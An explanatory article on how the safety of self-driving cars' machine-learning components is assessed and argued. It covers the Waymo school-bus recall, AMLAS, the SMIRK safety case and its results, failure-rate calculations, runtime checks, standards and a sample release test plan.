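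Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference combines the data with a complete description of the assessor's prior beliefs. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets its design target. It then considers every complete description that fits these beliefs and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the safety claim.

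The paper concludes that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, an assessor might treat all four failures as misses because misses are worse. The record would then show no false alarms in 50,000 decisions, which would create unjustified confidence in the monitor's ability to avoid them.

If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, even a detailed log does not show whether the braking was necessary. To label it as necessary or not, analysts have to simulate the drive without the braking, and the result depends on what the simulated pedestrian does. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in these labels. Their main model also treats successive decisions as independent, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. Their log is synthetic, so the study does not measure how reliable any real car is.

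### A software fix that needed checking

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own explanation, traces the fault to software released on 20 August.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The change to prediction caused a planning failure even though the rule about making way had not changed. Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault, but the new version was worse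 in this respect than the old one. Methods for carrying evidence between versions assume that this will not happen.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. By then, Austin's school district had reported another violation after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

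A later incident had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the software alone would not have caught the worker's mistake, and a better camera model would not have stopped the car from passing if it still followed the worker's answer.

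On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

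Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer, so the fix may still have reduced the rate. If there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 48 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by three quarters. To judge the change, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. To support a claim of less than one violation in 1,000 encounters, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 stopped school buses without passing any illegally.

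## Combining the evidence in a safety case before deployment

A new car has no driving record, and the record of an earlier software version may not apply to it. The people who approve it have to rely on tests on recorded data, track runs and simulations, each of which covers only part of the risk. A safety case combines these results to support a decision about the whole car.

### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

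*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as consisting of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a record such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its camera system misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in the approved city, and its evidence is a test in which the system found all 300 people. The manufacturer has to explain why those 300 people are similar enough to the people the car will meet. If the team filmed all of them in July, the result is correct but is weak evidence about people in winter coats, and filming another 3,000 people in July would not make it stronger.

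A full safety case argues that the car is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. This top claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the detector finds pedestrians, that the planner slows the car early enough and that the brakes respond. Engineers often draw the claims as a tree in which every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this structure to learned components such as pedestrian detectors. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers write the part of the argument that the stage supports.

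1. **Scope.** Engineers work out how the component could contribute to a dangerous failure of the whole car and give it a safety requirement in ordinary terms. In one example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement can be less strict if another part of the car or a human driver would catch the error.
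2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into something measurable. "Correct position" can become a rule that a bounding box is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what the images must show and collects separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Training.** The developers train the model, record their choices and test it on the second set.
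5. **Verification.** The team tests the model on the third set, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the full system, test it there and record the errors they expect, so that other parts of the car can allow for them.

The team may have to return to an earlier stage after a poor result. If verification shows that the detector misses children, the team may need more images of children, or it may reconsider the requirement. Weakening the requirement is acceptable only if the engineers can show that the car would still be safe.

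AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car are right. If the hazard analysis left out people sitting in the road, a detector could pass every later stage and still miss them.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues had already worked through parts of the method in 2020, for a system that detects pedestrians at crossings. They set requirements for the detector's performance and for the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of its data. Later teams reused many of these requirements.

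### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK does not have to detect people who are sitting or lying down.

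The radar first finds an object and calculates whether the car would hit it within four seconds. If so, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a runtime check compares the image with the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes both checks. The radar can't serve as a backup for the camera, because the car brakes only if both detect the person.

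In its hazard analysis, the team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe error but noted that the driver could still brake. It rated unnecessary braking as less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The error limits set for the detector fit this judgement, since they allow it to miss 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres but to raise only one false alarm per 1,000 images. This reasoning could not justify the 7 per cent limit in a driverless car, which has no driver to brake.

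The images show eight simulated people, each in 616 scenes with different speeds, directions and distances. Three of them (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) appear only in the final verification set. That set has 208,884 images, including some of cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With runtime check |
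|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| More than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Recall within 80 metres is 99.9 per cent without the check and 98.0 per cent with it.

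Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement when the runtime check is on. This is doubtful for the requirement in the last row of the results table. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the table uses a limit of 3 per cent. By the written limit, the detector fails on false alarms without the check and on repeated misses with it.

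The results by subset show who bears the cost of the check. The recall figures here cover all distances.

| Images of | Detector alone | With runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| People less than 50 m away | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| People running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| People cut off by the edge of the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| The businesswoman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The road worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
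| The child | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The child's lower recall comes mostly from distances over 80 metres, which the requirements do not cover. Within 80 metres, the child's recall is 99.4 per cent even with the check.

The runtime check added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were images of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The check is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but it also rejected the road worker, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object, so a single error can prevent braking for the whole encounter.

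The team then tested the full system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The six people and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, so the 25 pedestrian scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, although the team says they do.

Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. In the other, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hit them at almost full speed. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the car would have hit them at about 42 km/h, so the brakes seem to have acted very late, even though SMIRK recognised the person at once. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is only that the car starts to brake.

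Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The simulated scenes contain only what a script adds, so they included very few things that the detector could mistake for a person. All pedestrians also have the same radar signature. The narrow set of people is at least as important a limit, because even 208,884 images of three figures are weak evidence about real pedestrians, who vary much more. Even this restricted system needed 34 safety documents, including data sets and test logs.

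### From a target for the vehicle to a requirement on the model

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent requirement from an example in AMLAS and confirmed in simulation that it worked for SMIRK. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead calculates the requirement from the failure rate allowed for the whole system. He notes that Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their chosen values but explain little about how those values follow from a safety target.

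Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while taxiing. The safety analysis allows it to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

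P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. A miss rate of 12.4 per cent per image just meets the target. Pai requires at most 10 per cent, which gives one failure in about 20,000 operations. At 20 per cent, the system would fail once in about 260.

Misses in consecutive images are not independent, as noted earlier, so a recall of 90 per cent per image may not be enough for a very reliable system. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 90 per cent of images in 1 per cent of encounters, for instance when the sun is low, and in about 9 per cent of images in all other encounters. Its average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but it fails in about one encounter in 100, which is 50 times the target.

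Pai acknowledges the problem and concludes that testers can use the formula to set a requirement but not to verify that a system meets it. They also have to check the failure rate over whole encounters. By the rule of three for tests without a failure, they would need 15,000 independent encounters in which the system never overlooks a sign. Pai also leaves out false alarms, which he notes makes his requirements too optimistic.

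The same calculation can set a requirement for detecting pedestrians. But at 10 images a second, waiting for the sixth detection delays braking by at least half a second.

### When two safeguards fail together

A car may have a second safeguard, such as a laser sensor that can trigger the brakes by itself. The expected number of collisions per hour is then

encounters per hour × chance that the camera system misses × chance that the second safeguard fails

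Take an invented car that meets a person stepping into its path once in 100 hours. The target is one collision in 10 million hours, and the second safeguard fails in 1 per cent of such encounters. The camera system may then miss at most

10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.001

or one person in 1,000.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Heavy rain can both blind a camera and scatter a laser sensor's light. The next table keeps both average failure rates the same but concentrates the failures in rain at night.

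| Conditions | Share of encounters | Camera system misses | Second safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at night | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| All others | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Average | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

Multiplying the average failure rates of the camera and the laser would give 0.001 per cent for a double failure. The true figure is 0.025 per cent, so the car would have 25 times as many collisions as the target allows. Separate tests would not reveal this, because each sensor meets its own requirement on average. The manufacturer has to run both on the same encounters and count how often they fail together. In this example, excluding heavy rain at night from the operating conditions would bring the collision rate well below the target.

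A human driver is not an independent safeguard either. Darkness makes pedestrians harder for both the camera and the driver to see, and drivers pay less attention to the road when the system usually works.

### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime check runs while the car is driving and looks for signs that the model's output may be unreliable. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples of what it might have to catch. A car developed for Europe may meet a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its operating conditions. It may meet a rare European sign that hardly appears in the training data. It may also misread a sign it was trained on, because the training did not work properly. A check that compares new images with the training data can flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it will probably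 accept the misread sign because it resembles the training data.

SMIRK checks images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The developers train it on familiar images, so it usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones less well. The check averages the squared differences between the original and reconstructed pixels and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold.

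The autoencoder worked better when the team gave it only the contents of the bounding box rather than the whole camera image. With the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but not a simple shape in front of the car, because the background made up most of the picture. Within 10 metres, the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people, probably because the training data had few close images, so the team switched it off at that range.

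In the verification test, the check reduced false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It cannot reduce misses, because it only examines objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians. A car would need a separate check of the whole image to warn of conditions in which the detector may miss people.

The car's response to a warning is as important as the check that produces it. SMIRK does not brake for an object it flags as unfamiliar. That is defensible when a driver is in control, but a driverless car should slow down if it cannot tell whether the object ahead is a person. Hodge and colleagues say the manufacturer must also plan how it will respond to warnings from cars in use, because these warnings may show that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds.

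### Standards and approval rules

ISO 26262, the established car-safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as in the earlier skateboarder example, but not deliberate attacks. According to Borg and colleagues, who summarise a draft of ISO 21448, developers list the conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, test the situations they know about and search for ones they don't. If the remaining risk is unreasonable, they have to change the system.

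ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable data, and an evidence-backed argument that the component meets those requirements. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It makes the safety case the central document and lists the topics the case must address. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements after release to check whether the safety case's claims still hold. These standards are voluntary, and none of them sets a pass mark such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

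Approval rules differ in how closely they follow this approach.

- **United States:** Manufacturers certify their own cars against the federal safety standards. FMVSS 127 sets tests that a car has to pass and does not require a safety case.
- **European Union:** Regulation 2022/1426 has covered fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer has to document its safety concept, and the approval authority assesses this, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested.
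- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned to bring the full approval scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Its code of practice for trials already asks companies to prepare a safety case.
- **United Nations:** In substance, the rules adopted in June 2026 and described earlier require a safety case.

### A release test plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical car that drives itself on city streets, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h. Three of the pass conditions come from published sources, and the others are illustrative.

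| Claim | Test | Pass condition | Basis | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who step into the car's path | 3,000 independent encounters | No misses | Illustrative | The car may not reach its collision target |
| Misses do not cluster | Five-image sequences of people within 80 m | More than one miss in at most 1% of sequences | Borg and colleagues | The tracker may lose people |
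| Positions are accurate | Comparison with measured positions within 80 m | Errors of at most 50 cm | Borg and colleagues | The car may brake too late |
| Crossing prediction does not depend on a human driver's braking | Exchange car speeds between clips | Recall falls by at most 2 points | Illustrative | Scores on recordings overstate performance in a driverless car |
| The detector finds partly hidden people | People grouped by visible share and hidden body part, at equal distances | At most twice the miss rate for visible people | Illustrative | The car has to pass parked vehicles more slowly |
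| The detector works for rare groups and conditions | 300 people in each, including children at night and wheelchair users | No misses | Illustrative | The detector needs more training data, or the approval must exclude a condition such as fog |
| Performance transfers | Leave one district, month or camera out of the training data and test on it | Recall falls by at most 2 points | Illustrative | The model depends on details of the recordings |
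| Crossing probabilities are calibrated | Compare predictions near the braking threshold with outcomes | Of people given 5%, 4 to 6% cross | Illustrative | The planner may brake too late or too often |
| The runtime check accepts real people | Run it on every group in the plan | It rejects at most 0.1% of each group | Illustrative | The check removes protection from some people |
| The whole car avoids pedestrians | FMVSS 127 pedestrian runs | No contact | FMVSS 127 | The log has to show whether the camera, planner or brakes caused the failure |
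| An update is no worse | Repeat all tests and compare the versions case by case | No new misses | Illustrative | The company holds the update back |

Some of these tests need more people than testers might expect from the pass conditions. Testers need about 1,700 people in each of two places to measure the difference in recall between them to within two percentage points, assuming a recall of about 90 per cent. The calibration test needs about 1,800 people with a predicted probability near 5 per cent.

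The update test compares individual cases because two versions with the same recall can miss different people. The testers also have to add new cases each time. Otherwise, developers will gradually tune the system to the old ones, even if they never train on them. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice. A carmaker using such a model would need a contract that prevents changes until the carmaker has repeated the tests.

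Safety cases for newer driving systems that take instructions in ordinary language need further claims. A passenger might, for example, tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, one such system that runs in the CARLA simulator. The safety case therefore includes the claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones.

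### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A manufacturer writes a safety case because it wants to release the car. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence against it.

This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such documents "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

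Problems can arise without any intention to mislead. SMIRK's two limits for repeated misses may be a misprint, but the choice between them decides whether the system passes. The manufacturer can prevent such problems by registering each pass condition and the reason for it with the assessor before the test. The assessor should also see the number and severity of collisions separately, so that a crash at almost full speed is not overlooked among the passes.

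Another remedy is to have a separate team try to disprove the case. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence is correct a "defeater". For the claim that SMIRK recognises people whatever they look like, a defeater would be that the runtime check rejects people in unusual clothing. The team would then test people in many kinds of clothing, and the claim would stand only if the check accepted them.

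Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited companies check that each safety case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. A shared register would store the approved versions so regulators could compare systems and trace changes. An outside assessor can still miss what the manufacturer does not disclose, and may hesitate to reject the case if the manufacturer is paying them.

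Publishing a safety case lets anyone look for errors in it. The SMIRK team released its code, data and safety documents, so outsiders can find the conflicting limits and the rejected road worker. Carmakers are unlikely to publish as much. Even in this simulator project, the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the team largely removed the record of which partner had done what. A regulator could instead require access to the full case and publish only the claims, pass conditions and results.
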